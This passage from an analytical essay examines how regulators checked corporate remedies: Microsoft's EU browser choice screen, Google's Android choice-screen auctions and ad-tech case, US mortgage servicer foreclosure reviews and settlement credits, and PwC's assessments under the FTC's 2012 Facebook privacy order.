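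Microsoft disputed this but offered changes in October 2009. That December the Commission made an amended version binding for five years through a commitment decision, so it never ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the law.

### What Microsoft offered

The main change was a choice screen, a page that would let Windows users in Europe install other browsers if their default was Internet Explorer. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16.12.2009* (2009) sets out the terms. The screen listed the 12 most widely used browsers, with the top five visible first and the other seven after the user scrolled sideways. Microsoft paid for the screen and could not charge other companies for a place on it. Computer makers could install any browser and turn Internet Explorer off, and Microsoft promised not to retaliate against them.

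Microsoft's first draft was worse because it showed the browsers in a fixed order, inside an Internet Explorer window, and included no monitoring. The European Commission gave outsiders a month to comment, and many of them objected that the fixed order favoured the browsers in the left and middle positions. Microsoft switched to a random order and removed the window's menus. To address the complaint about monitoring, it promised to report to the Commission after six months and then once a year. The Commission accepted this as a way of ensuring full compliance, although Microsoft would be reporting on its own conduct.

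Microsoft's browser choice screen was popular at first. Users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010, according to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2013). *Choice Screen Auctions* (2020), by the Stanford economist Ostrovsky, notes that Opera's European downloads more than doubled after the launch. These figures overstate the screen's effect, because some users would have found another browser anyway, and Internet Explorer was also losing users in countries without a screen.

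### Fourteen months without a screen

In February 2011 Microsoft released Service Pack 1, a large update to Windows 7. Computers with this version did not show the choice screen because of what Microsoft later called a technical error. In its final decision, the European Commission found that the lapse lasted from May 2011 to July 2012 and affected 15 million users. Some early reports, such as IT Pro's *EU to revisit Microsoft browser case*, had dated the suspected breach from the update's release.

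Microsoft filed a compliance report in December 2011, about seven months into the lapse. It later said, in a statement quoted by eWeek, that it had believed it was complying. The Commission did not find the error either. It opened an investigation in July 2012 after receiving complaints, according to Mondaq. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, said that month that he had "trusted the company's reports were accurate". An official could have checked them by setting up a new computer with the affected version of Windows.

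In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each affected user. It was the first fine for breaking a commitment decision, a procedure the Commission had by then used 29 times. The law firm Jones Day (2013) calculated that the fine was 1.02% of Microsoft's yearly turnover, which is about a tenth of the maximum. The Commission treated Microsoft's cooperation with the investigation as a mitigating factor.

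There is no evidence that Microsoft left the screen out on purpose, but a company's incentives also affect what it notices. The missing screen kept users on Internet Explorer, so hardly anyone at Microsoft had a reason to look for the fault. If the same update had stopped Internet Explorer from opening, Microsoft would have heard about it within days. Competitors had a motive to look, and they could check their own download figures. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, later estimated that it had lost six to nine million downloads because of the lapse.

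Almunia acknowledged that the Commission had supervised the remedy too lightly. According to Pinsent Masons' *Regulator will be 'stricter' in monitoring commitments made to resolve competition concerns*, he said the Commission had left the monitoring to Microsoft because the commitment was "straightforward", and Microsoft had then reported "erroneously". He promised stricter monitoring and said the Commission could use independent trustees to check that companies kept their commitments. Alan Davis, a competition lawyer at the firm, was surprised that the Commission had not required a trustee in 2009. He added that regulators rely on companies' reports because checking for themselves is slow and expensive.

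That is true of many remedies, but this one was unusually easy to check. The Commission treated its simplicity as a reason to trust Microsoft, but it also meant that a few spot checks would probably be enough. By October 2012 the Commission was doing its own checks. Before Windows 8 was released, it told Microsoft that users who chose another browser should not face unnecessary warnings, as Pinsent Masons reported.

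### How Google sold places on its screen

In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.3 billion over Android, its phone operating system. This time the Commission did find a violation, ruling that Google had illegally tied its search app and its Chrome browser to its app store, so that practically every Android phone sold in Europe came with both. It ordered Google to end the practice and let Google decide how.

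Google introduced choice screens for search engines and browsers in 2019. That August it announced that other search companies would have to bid for places on the search screen. It held the first auctions in January 2020, for places starting in March.

Google ran a separate auction in each of 31 European countries and repeated them every few months. A search company with a free app in Google's app store could enter by stating how much it would pay each time a user in that country picked it from the choice screen. The three highest bidders appeared on new phones next to Google, which did not have to bid. When a user picked one of the three, the phone installed that company's app and made its search engine the default in Chrome. A company paid Google only when a user picked it, and the price per selection was the fourth-highest bid.

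Google called the auction a "fair and objective method" of choosing who appeared, and said the revenue would help it keep developing Android. Charging for places also made commercial sense, since Google itself was paying Apple an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion a year to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. But the Android screen was supposed to repair the effects of an illegal practice, and Microsoft had not been allowed to charge for its screen.

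### Why the payment rule mattered

Ostrovsky showed that the auction's outcome depends heavily on whether companies pay when a user picks them or when they appear on the screen. Suppose five search companies bid under Google's rules in a country where 1,000 people are about to set up new phones.

| Company | Revenue per user | Share of people who pick it if it appears | Value of appearing to all 1,000 people |
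|---|---|---|---|
| A | €30 | 1% | €300 |
| B | €25 | 1% | €250 |
| C | €20 | 2% | €400 |
| D | €12 | 8% | €960 |
| E | €8 | 6% | €480 |

Under Google's rule, each company bids what one user is worth to it. A company gains nothing by bidding less, because a winner pays the fourth-highest bid, not its own. A, B and C win and pay D's bid of €12 per user. Together they attract 40 users, so Google collects €480 and keeps the other 960.

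If companies instead paid to appear, they would bid the amounts in the last column. D, E and C would win, and each would pay A's bid of €300. Google would collect €900 and, because the winners would attract 160 people, keep 840 users. Google's actual rule brings in €420 less in fees but leaves it with 120 more users. That is better for Google if each of those users is worth more than €3.50, and in this example even the least profitable competitor earns €8.

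Ostrovsky proved a more general version with a simple model, in which two companies compete for one place and their popularity and revenue per user vary at random. When the winner pays per installation, popularity does not affect who wins, so on average a user picks the winner 50% of the time. When the winner pays per appearance, the figure is about 61%. As the number of bidders grows, the winner's popularity approaches 100% under payment per appearance but stays at 50% under payment per installation.

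A search company can also change how popular it is. It can show fewer adverts or collect less data, which attracts users but earns less from each of them. Ostrovsky represents this as a fixed total, *t*, that the company divides between its popularity, *q*, and its revenue per user, *t − q*. If it pays per appearance, the fee is the same however many people pick it. It therefore maximises *q × (t − q)* and sets its popularity at half the total. If it pays per installation, it owes the fee for every user it attracts and maximises *q × (t − q − fee)*. The best choice is then

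*q = (t − fee) / 2*

More bidders push up the fee, so each company makes its product less popular and more profitable per user. In equilibrium with *n* bidders, each company sets its product's popularity at *t / (n + 1)*, which is a third of the total, *t*, with two bidders and a tenth with nine. With very many bidders, hardly anyone would pick the winner, and Google would keep nearly all the users.

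This second result is less certain to have occurred in practice. Ostrovsky had no direct evidence that the auction led any search company to redesign its product, and one year may have been too short for that. In the paper's first version, he disclosed that he had advised several firms on earning money from internet search. His analysis appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2023.

### Who won, and who objected

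Google held four rounds of auctions in each of the 31 countries in 2020, for a total of 124 auctions. Ostrovsky compared the winners with the popularity of their apps in March 2021.

| Search engine | Auctions won, out of 124 | App installations worldwide | User rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info.com | 124 | over 100,000 | 4.1 |
| PrivacyWall | 76 | over 100,000 | 4.2 |
| DuckDuckGo | 67 | over 10 million | 4.8 |
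| GMX | 51 | over 10,000 | 4.5 |
| Yandex | 32 | over 100 million | 4.5 |
| Bing | 25 | over 10 million | 4.4 |
| Ecosia | 2 | over 5 million | 4.6 |

Info.com won a place in every country in every round of the auctions, although its app had only 74 user reviews, compared with more than a million for DuckDuckGo's. Ostrovsky found no meaningful correlation between a search engine's popularity, measured by app installations, and the number of auctions it won. The installation figures are worldwide, so they are only a rough guide to what Europeans wanted. Most of Yandex's users, for example, were in Russia and other former Soviet countries.

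DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, won in every country in the first two rounds, in four countries in the third, and only in Belgium in the fourth. The company said it had been "priced out" because its commitment to privacy meant it earned less per search. Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, stayed out of the first auction because it did not want to spend its income on a bidding war with profit-driven companies.

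In June 2021 Google announced that places on its choice screen would be free, citing "further feedback from the Commission". Neither side explained what the feedback was, but Ostrovsky thinks the success of search engines that few people had heard of probably played an important part. From that September, the screen showed the five most popular search engines in each country, including Google, above up to seven others, with each group in random order. After two years, Google's layout was much like that of Microsoft's 2009 screen.

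The auction had little visible effect on market shares. In February 2021, almost a year after the screen appeared, Yandex had 1.34% of mobile searches in Europe, Bing 0.51%, DuckDuckGo 0.38% and Ecosia 0.22%. Info.com and PrivacyWall did not show up in the statistics. The payment rule was only part of the reason. People saw the screen when they set up a new phone, so even a better design would have reached users slowly. Many Europeans may also prefer Google.

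In 2017, Google agreed with Russia's competition authority to show a choice screen without an auction, and Yandex's share of searches on Android phones there rose by more than ten percentage points over the next two years. The comparison is only partial, because Yandex was already a strong competitor and the agreement also stopped Google from requiring phone makers to favour its search engine. A choice screen seems to help most when it shows a product that many people already want, and Google's auction made such a product less likely to appear.

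### The case for leaving the means to Google

The Commission had good reasons not to design the screen itself. It would have had to decide how many search engines to show, how to rank them, how often to ask users and what the phone should do after they chose. Like any agency that writes detailed orders for a system it has never run, it would probably have got some of these decisions wrong. By ordering Google to end the practice, the Commission kept Google responsible for the result and could threaten further fines if the screen did not work.

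There was some reason to use an auction, since a screen has room for only a few names and choosing them by popularity favours companies that are already well known. Ostrovsky argues that Google could have kept the auction and changed only the payment rule. Companies could have bid per appearance, or Google could have multiplied each bid per installation by the chance that a user would pick the company. Google already makes a similar adjustment in its main business, search adverts, where its auctions account for how likely people are to click. It therefore had the expertise to do this, but that does not prove it chose the rule it did in order to keep more users.

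These arguments justify letting Google write the first draft, but not putting that draft into use without a proper test. Microsoft's screen improved because competitors could comment before it became binding, and they caught the problem with listing browsers in a fixed order. The Android order had no comment stage. Google's paid screen then ran for about 18 months, and most people who bought a phone in that time would not see the free version until they replaced the phone. Ostrovsky found the flaw from public information within a year, so an outside economist with access to the rules could have found it before the first auction.

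### Asking Google again: the advertising case

In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services in online advertising. Google runs a publisher ad server, which many websites use to sell advertising space. It also runs AdX, an exchange that auctions the space, and tools that advertisers use to bid for it. So it works for both the seller and the buyer and also runs the auction. According to Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google's ad tech monopoly*, the Commission found, for example, that Google had let AdX react to other exchanges' bids in ways its competitors could not.

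The Commission's preliminary view was that only selling part of these services would end the conflict of interest. But it put off deciding on a break-up by asking Google to propose its own solution first, as Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités* (2026) describes. In November 2025 Google submitted a plan mainly of behavioural remedies, which are promises to act differently while keeping the business.

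Google predictably preferred a behavioural remedy to a sale. A sale would remove its reason to favour AdX, whereas a behavioural remedy leaves that reason in place and requires Google to act against it for as long as the remedy lasts. Checking compliance also means inspecting bidding software, which is much harder than noticing that a browser choice screen is missing. But a remedy is not necessarily inadequate just because the company prefers it, and a US judge reached a similar conclusion after a trial.

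The US Justice Department had won a case over much of the same conduct in April 2025 and asked the court to make Google sell AdX and its publisher ad server. Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, refused in September 2026. *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that she called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead connect its services to competing ones, let websites move their data to other ad servers and stop using several rules that favoured AdX. It must also appoint an internal monitor to track its compliance. Google and the Justice Department still have to settle the details of a ban on discriminatory bidding.

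Kirkwood reads the ruling as based partly on the view that Google's advertising systems are too closely integrated to separate. If so, the way a company builds its products can limit the remedies a court will later consider. The ruling also makes a European sale harder, since Google would have to split off a business in Europe that it keeps whole in America. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the ruling with the Commission's position that only a sale would work. In September 2026, a year after the fine, the Commission had still not decided.

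For search data, however, the Commission set the terms itself. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to share this data with competitors. In July 2026 the Commission concluded that Google's own way of doing this had failed, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* reports. Within six months of opening proceedings, it had specified what data Google must share, who qualifies and how to set the price. Companies that want the data must first pass an independent audit. Google can still assess whether a particular recipient poses a serious security or privacy risk, according to Pala (2026), in *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*. The sharing must begin in January 2027.

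## Mortgage servicers: reviewers hired by the banks, and relief counted by formula

In 2011 American bank regulators wanted to know which of more than four million households had lost money, or a home, because a bank had mishandled their mortgage, and the evidence was in the banks' own files. This was much harder to check than Microsoft's choice screen, which the European Commission could have checked by setting up one computer.

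A mortgage servicer collects the payments on home loans, answers borrowers' questions and starts foreclosure when a borrower stops paying. Banks own many of the largest servicers. In September 2010, allegations emerged that employees at several servicers had signed foreclosure documents without checking them. Regulators examined 14 servicers and found critical weaknesses in how they handled foreclosures.

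In April 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued consent orders. The orders required each servicer to hire a consultant to find the borrowers the servicer had harmed, and then to compensate those borrowers, a process called the Independent Foreclosure Review. In February 2012 the five largest servicers also agreed to the National Mortgage Settlement with the federal government and 49 states, in which they promised about $25 billion, most of it as relief for borrowers.

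### How the banks came to hire their own reviewers

Each servicer proposed a consultant. The regulators reviewed the firm's independence and then approved an engagement letter that set out how the firm would work, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Seven consulting and accounting firms covered the first 14 servicers, and two more servicers joined later.

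At the Senate Banking Committee's April 2013 hearing, *Outsourcing Accountability?*, officials explained the arrangement. Daniel Stipano of the OCC said consultants bring expertise, extra staff and a "fresh pair of eyes". Richard Ashton of the Federal Reserve said they do work that the bank would normally have to do itself but has shown it cannot. On Ashton's account, the consultant is a contractor helping the bank fix its problems, whereas borrowers who saw "independent" in the review's name probably expected an inspector.

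Outsiders could not easily judge how close the firms were to the banks. Williams (2011), testifying for the OCC, told the Senate that the agency had published the engagement letters in November 2011 but blacked out the fees and the descriptions of past work. It was publicly known, however, that Deloitte, which reviewed JPMorgan Chase's foreclosures, had earlier audited Washington Mutual and Bear Stearns, whose mortgage businesses JPMorgan had taken over. Many lawmakers objected to banks hiring firms that had worked for them before, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Better Markets' *GAO* (2014).

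The OCC dismissed one consultant in May 2012 over concerns about its independence. It warned another in writing more than once that its work needed to improve, but the firm had not fixed the problems when the review ended. Stipano refused to name this firm to the senators because the OCC treats such information as confidential.

None of this proves that the consultants went easy on their clients. According to a letter to Representative Darrell Issa, published by Vote Smart, documents from the review confirmed widespread abuses at some servicers, including excessive fees and foreclosure steps against borrowers protected by bankruptcy law. There is better evidence that the consultants measured the same thing in different ways.

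### Fourteen ways of looking for harm

Borrowers could ask for a review of their case, and consultants also had to look for victims who had not asked. They read every file in some high-risk groups, such as borrowers in bankruptcy, and sampled files from others. Some files ran to more than 2,000 pages and took up to 50 hours to review. Each consultant wrote its own list of mostly yes-or-no questions for reviewers to answer. One list had about 2,600 questions and another had 16,000.

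The regulators specified a 3% margin of error and a 95% confidence level for the samples, but not what error rate the consultants should expect. Eight of the 14 plans assumed no errors, three assumed a rate of 3%, and three assumed 10%. A consultant that expects no errors needs only about 100 files. If 3% of the files contained errors, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so 100 clean files are good evidence that the true rate is lower. That conclusion no longer holds if the sample contains even one error. Other consultants drew about 370 files. GAO found that one plan called for more review after a single error and another only after five.

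These choices could decide whether anyone looked for further victims. If 1% of the files in a group contain errors, a consultant that samples 100 files and searches further after finding one error will do so about 63% of the time. One that samples 370 files and searches further only after finding five errors will do so about 31% of the time.

By December 2012 the preliminary rate of financial harm was 0.6% at one servicer and 23.9% at another, according to GAO's follow-up report, *Foreclosure Review* (2014). Most reviews were far from finished, and nobody could tell how much of the gap came from that, from the banks' conduct or from the consultants' methods. The regulators had not required a random sample of each servicer's whole population of borrowers to estimate the total number of victims, so they could not know when a consultant had found most of the victims.

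OCC and Federal Reserve staff replied that a single procedure was not feasible because the servicers had different loans and computer systems. Those differences justify some variation in the samples, but they do not explain why each law firm had to compile its own list of state foreclosure requirements when the regulators could have commissioned one list for all of them.

### Two billion dollars of reviewing

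The consultants had cost $1.7 billion by August 2012, and the press later reported a total near $2 billion. Finishing the work would have cost at least $2 billion more. By the end of 2012, the consultants for the servicers that settled first had completed about 14% of the files they were due to review, and the harmed borrowers were still waiting for compensation.

American Banker's *Foreclosure Reviews Exorbitant for Banks, Gold Mines for Consultants* reports that one servicer, ResCap, expected to pay the accounting firm PwC $12,500 for each of 20,000 loans, or $250 million in all, and to pay harmed homeowners between $35 million and $60 million. The review would have cost about $4 to $7 for every dollar of compensation.

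The usual worry is that a reviewer paid by the bank will find too little, but PwC also had a financial reason to prolong its review, because its staff billed by the hour, at rates of $235 to $630. The regulators decided how much work was enough but did not pay for it. They issued 29 joint pieces of guidance in about 17 months, and consultants told GAO that changes in the guidance forced them to retrain staff and redo files. The banks had a reason to limit the cost, but a bank under a consent order was badly placed to argue for a less thorough search. American Banker's *Democrats Chide Regulators over Failed Independent Foreclosure Review* reports that Stipano later admitted the regulators had "greatly underestimated the complexity of the task".

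### Payments by category

In January 2013 the regulators began replacing the review with a payment plan. Fifteen of the 16 servicers eventually accepted the plan, while OneWest continued with its review. The 15 agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and to provide $6 billion of help to prevent foreclosures.

The OCC prepared two estimates for the negotiations. The first combined the $859 million that servicers had set aside for compensation with the $2 billion still needed for consultants, for a total of $2.9 billion that the servicers might be willing to pay. The second applied the average harm rate so far, 6.5%, to all eligible borrowers, which gave $1.2 billion in compensation.

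At the April hearing, Ashton conceded that the deal was "not a perfect agreement" but said any alternative would have meant delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren answered that delay was no reason to pick a number out of the air, according to *Foreclosure Review Hearings Show It's Time to Burn Down the OCC* (2013), a post on Naked Capitalism, a blog hostile to the regulators. GAO criticised the OCC for not testing its assumptions, then tested them itself and found the cash sum reasonable. Even if every servicer had harmed borrowers at the highest rate reported, compensation would have been $3.7 billion.

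The Wall Street Journal reported that a full review could have given consumers $1.5 billion more. This figure matches the gap between the $3.9 billion and the roughly $5.4 billion that GAO estimated for another two years of review. But $4.6 billion of the $5.4 billion was the cost of the reviews, so most of it would have gone to consultants.

The total was easier to defend than the way it was distributed. Servicers sorted borrowers into 11 categories using facts in their computer systems, such as whether the bank had approved a request to change the loan's terms. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000. More than half of the borrowers were due to receive $300, according to American Banker's *OCC Offers Update on Compliance with Foreclosure Settlement*. If 6.5% of the 4.4 million had been harmed, the OCC's $1.2 billion would have been about $4,200 per harmed borrower. The cash payments averaged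 less than $900 because they also went to borrowers whom the bank had not harmed.

GAO showed how arbitrary the payments could be with a hypothetical service member who had lost a home, but whose legal protections the servicer had respected. One servicer would pay this person $125,000, another $3,000 and a third $300, depending on what data were missing and whether the servicer had chosen to have a consultant check such files. Where data were missing, the regulators told servicers to use the highest category they could not rule out. This protected borrowers from a bank's poor records, but the total was fixed, so any extra money came out of other borrowers' payments and cost the bank nothing.

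The plan also weakened the link between a bank's conduct and what it paid, because the regulators generally split the bill among servicers according to how many eligible borrowers each had. For example, if two servicers each had 100,000 eligible borrowers, and one harmed 1% of them while the other harmed 24%, each would pay about $89 million. At $4,200 per victim, the harm would be about $4 million at the first and $100 million at the second.

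Thomas Curry, who headed the OCC, said the plan would get "more money to more people much more quickly" (American Banker, *OCC's Curry Defends Ending Foreclosure Reviews Early*). He was right. The payment administrator issued nearly 90% of the cheques in April 2013, and borrowers who cashed them kept the right to sue. But by the time the regulators adopted the plan, they were choosing between a bad review and rough payments. They could have had a better option if they had tested the review on a few thousand files in 2011.

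### Six billion dollars of help that many banks were already giving

The $6 billion was a weaker remedy than the cash. Servicers could meet this obligation with loan modifications, which make a mortgage easier to repay, or with short sales. In a short sale, the bank lets the borrower sell the home for less than the debt and may write off the rest, so the borrower avoids foreclosure but still loses the home.

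The orders credited every action at the loan's full unpaid balance. A servicer that made a small change to a $235,000 mortgage earned $235,000 of credit, even if it forgave none of the debt. About 25,500 modifications of loans that size would have met the whole $6 billion requirement. Servicers could instead give money to housing counsellors or add to the cash fund, and seven of the 15 chose a cash option.

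GAO interviewed seven servicers, and four expected to meet their obligation with what they were already doing. Another servicer reported that in the first six months of 2013 its short sales had covered 87% of its obligation, and its loan modifications were worth about seven times the obligation. It had provided this relief under its existing programmes, so the order required nothing more of it and the net sanction was zero.

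The regulators could have foreseen this from the loan-by-loan data the OCC already collected on several servicers' modifications, but they analysed none of it before agreeing to the $6 billion obligation. They included the obligation partly because the National Mortgage Settlement had a similar one.

### What a written-off dollar was worth

The National Mortgage Settlement measured relief more carefully. Of the $25 billion, about $20 billion was relief that the banks had to earn as credits, and a table in the court orders set the exchange rates. The main ones for first mortgages were these:

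| What the bank does | Credit per dollar written off | Write-offs needed for $1 billion of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the debt on a loan it owns | $1.00 | $1 billion |
| Reduces the debt on a loan that investors own | $0.45 | $2.2 billion |
| Writes off the remaining debt after a short sale, on a loan it owns | $0.45 | $2.2 billion |
| Writes off the remaining debt after a short sale, on a loan that investors own | $0.20 | $5 billion |

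The lower rates reflect who pays and what the borrower gets. If a bank writes $100,000 off its own loan, it takes the loss and earns $100,000 of credit. If it writes the same amount off a loan it only services, the investors take the loss and the bank earns $45,000 of credit. A short sale earns less than a debt reduction on the same loan because the borrower has to leave the home and because the bank had little chance of collecting the shortfall.

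Even at the lower rate, a short sale could leave a bank better off than a foreclosure. Suppose a family owes $250,000 on a house worth $150,000, and a foreclosure would bring the bank $130,000 after legal costs and delay. With a short sale, the bank receives $150,000 and writes off the remaining $100,000. It gets $20,000 more than it would from a foreclosure and also earns $45,000 of credit.

Across a whole portfolio, the formula could reduce a large obligation to a small cost. Consider a bank that has to earn $1 billion of credit:

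- It writes off $800 million in short sales on its own loans, all of which it had planned anyway. This earns $360 million.
- It reduces the debt on investors' loans by $1.2 billion, which earns $540 million.
- It reduces the debt on its own loans by $100 million, which earns $100 million.

The bank can announce $2.1 billion of gross relief. Borrowers receive $1.3 billion they would not otherwise have had, but the bank's own additional write-offs are only $100 million. Its net sanction is even lower if some of those reductions prevent foreclosures that would have cost it more. This mix meets the settlement's main limits, which required at least 60% of the credit to come from reducing first and second mortgages and at least 30% from first mortgages.

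The example is deliberately favourable to the bank, and the actual mix of relief varied, but short sales made up about $13 billion of the $26 billion in gross relief that the banks had reported by September 2012. In total, the banks gave over $50 billion in gross relief to more than 600,000 households and received a little over $20 billion in credit for it, an average of about 40 cents per dollar. How much of this relief was additional is unknown, because the settlement did not compare it with what the banks had been giving before.

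Still, the table was a clear improvement on the $6 billion programme, which copied the idea but left out the exchange rates. GAO compared the two methods for a bank that owes $100 million and meets the obligation only by forgiving debt on loans of average size. The bank would help 425 borrowers under the regulators' rule and about 1,452 under the settlement's method.

### A monitor with fixed tests

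The settlement also set 304 standards for how the banks had to treat borrowers, including requirements for accurate documents and a single contact person for each borrower. Joseph Smith, a former banking commissioner of North Carolina, monitored compliance. The governments selected him, and the banks paid his expenses. He answered to a committee from two federal departments and 15 states and reported to the federal court in Washington.

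Smith described his method in the Senate Banking Committee's *Helping Homeowners Harmed by Foreclosures* (2013), the record of a hearing that April. He measured compliance with 29 tests, which he called metrics. On most of them, a bank failed if more than 5% of the sampled files contained an error. Each bank's own staff ran the tests, and accountants working for Smith checked the results. A bank that failed had to correct the problem and, if the errors were widespread, compensate borrowers. If the bank did not do so, the court could order it to comply or impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $5 million for some repeat failures.

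These penalties are small for a large bank, so the arrangement depended on publicity and on the cost of compensating borrowers. There were also only 29 tests for 304 standards, so a bank that knew the tests could concentrate on them and neglect the standards they didn't cover. Smith used complaints from borrowers and their lawyers to look for gaps in the tests, and he added four more tests later in 2013.

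The bigger weakness was that the banks tested themselves first. In 2014 an employee of Ocwen, a servicer that had taken over many of ResCap's loans, told Smith's office that the company's internal testers were unreliable. Smith investigated, concluded he could not trust some of their results, and had an outside firm repeat the tests. His accountants' routine checks had not exposed the problem, but he had the authority to order new tests once he knew of it.

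### Choosing the reviewer and choosing the measure

Banks paid for the checking under both remedies, so that alone cannot explain why one review collapsed and the other kept going. The reviews differed in at least two ways. The governments picked Smith, whereas the banks proposed their consultants. Smith also had 29 defined tests, while the consultants had to search for every kind of financial harm and mostly wrote their own questions. The second difference probably explains more of the delay and cost, because a consultant chosen by the OCC would still have faced 2,000-page files and changing guidance. Smith's job was also easier because he tested samples of current work rather than finding individual victims from past years.

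Most reform proposals dealt with the first difference. American Banker's *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews* reports that Representative Maxine Waters said contractors paid by the servicers had added nothing to the review's independence. American Banker's *Tensions Flare Between OCC and Bank Consultants* quotes a suggestion that regulators hire the consultants themselves. The OCC asked Congress for the power to penalise consultants, according to American Banker's *OCC Seeks Enforcement Powers Against Bank Consultants*. These changes address loyalty and poor work, but without a common test, even loyal reviewers would have produced results that nobody could compare.

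The choice of measure mattered just as much for the relief. Supporters of the credit system can fairly say that it delivered relief quickly. Smith told the senators that the banks had reported $46 billion of gross relief for 550,000 borrowers in 2012 alone. Relief on investors' loans also helped families, whoever paid for it, and the obligation may have kept some banks from cutting their existing programmes. These points support the credits as a way to help borrowers, but they do little to show that the credits punished the banks.

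Both agreements could have dealt with additionality by crediting only relief above a baseline. Suppose a bank normally provides $600 million of relief a year and has to provide $1 billion over two years. Its usual $1.2 billion would be more than enough under simple counting, but with a baseline it would have to provide $2.2 billion. Setting the baseline would have caused disputes, because a bank could argue that its normal level of relief was falling along with the number of struggling borrowers. Small errors would also have mattered. The servicer whose modifications came to seven times its obligation in six months would, at that pace, have reached 28 times the obligation in two years, so a baseline only 4% too low would have let it comply without doing anything extra. But even with a rough baseline, regulators would have seen how little they were asking of such a bank.

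## Facebook: privacy assessments built on the company's own statements

Under a 2012 privacy order, an outside firm tested statements that Facebook's managers had written, whereas the consultants who reviewed mortgage files mostly wrote their own questions. The firm reported in 2013 and 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls worked.

The order came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that Facebook had told users they could limit who saw their information, when outside app developers could collect it anyway. It also alleged that photos and videos stayed accessible after users deleted their accounts. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations and paid no fine. The FTC (2012) told a member of the public who wanted a fine that it had no authority to seek civil penalties for the violations in the complaint. But breaking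 the order could cost Facebook up to $16,000 per violation, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012).

### What the 2012 order required

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to set up a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. Facebook had to put an employee in charge, identify the risks and design controls, which are procedures meant to reduce those risks, such as privacy training for new employees. It also had to test the controls and adjust them when its business changed. Facebook decided which risks were serious and which controls to use.

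An outside professional had to assess the program after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, and an FTC official could veto the choice. Each report had to list the controls, explain how they met the order's requirements, and certify that they gave "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but it kept the later ones and handed them over on request.

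The FTC called these reviews "privacy audits". David Vladeck, who ran its consumer protection bureau, said auditors would "make sure [companies] are actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies. But an audit usually measures a company against criteria set by someone else. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, explains that in an assessment the company sets the standard itself.

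### Testing controls and testing outcomes

PwC began with the "management assertion", a document in which Facebook's managers stated that the company had a privacy program and described its controls. PwC then tested whether each control operated. Its *Report of Independent Accountants* (2017) describes how PwC examined this assertion against "Company-specific criteria", which Facebook's managers had also written.

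Suppose one control requires every app developer to accept terms that forbid selling users' data. The assessor picks 100 developers and finds that all of them accepted the terms, so the control passes. It would pass even if ten of them then sold the data, because the assessor checked only whether they had accepted the terms. To test whether developers obeyed the terms, the assessor would have to find out what they did with the data, for example by creating fake user profiles and watching where the profiles' details turned up.

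The assessor could also ask whether the terms were a sufficient safeguard. The 2012 order called for this by requiring each report to explain why the controls suited a company of Facebook's size and activities. PwC answered that Facebook's managers had developed the criteria with those things in mind, so it relied on the same judgement it was supposed to assess.

Testing controls has some advantages. It is a standard service with professional rules, and it catches a company that writes policies and then ignores them. Outcomes are harder to test because an assessor cannot easily follow data that has left the company.

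### Cambridge Analytica

A developer's personality quiz on Facebook collected data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken the quiz, because the app could also collect information about its users' friends. The developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Much of the collection took place in 2014, and Facebook found out about it in late 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK*.

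PwC could reach this conclusion without making a mistake in its tests, because the breach happened after the data had left Facebook. But Facebook already knew about the incident, and investigating it would have given PwC a reason to question Facebook's controls on developers. The 2012 order did not require the assessor to investigate known incidents, nor did it expressly require Facebook to tell the assessor everything relevant.

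In April 2018, a month after the scandal became front-page news, Megan Gray's *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) examined the published assessments of Facebook and of Google, which was under a similar order. Gray had worked at the FTC, and by the time of the IAPP article she worked for DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google in search.

The Google assessments covered just seven points, such as whether the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. One report treated search, email, YouTube and self-driving cars as a single program. Gray found nothing in either company's reports that mapped where users' data went, checked whether users understood what they had agreed to, or compared the company's conduct with the privacy promises its executives made in public. Google's first report covered a period in which, according to the FTC, the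 company had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, but the published version did not mention the case.

Gray quotes a security expert who compared this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Another expert gave the example that in an assessment, the assessor checks whether a company has a strong password policy, whereas in an audit, the auditor tries to set up an account with a weak password.

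Her best argument is that even honest companies can leave problems out of their statements, because managers cannot describe a problem they have not noticed. Most FTC privacy cases, she writes, come from problems the company overlooked. Microsoft's missing choice screen was this kind of failure. A company that does notice a problem has little reason to report it, because outsiders often never discover misuse of data.

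Gray called her paper a work in progress. She worked from heavily redacted copies, so some of what she missed may be under the redactions. She also accepted that a review based on management's assertions could be nearly as good as an audit if the controls were detailed enough. The FTC could get that detail by approving the assessment plan as well as the assessor. It had done so in a 2017 order against Upromise, a rewards company whose assessments had been too narrow in scope.

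### The 2019 settlement

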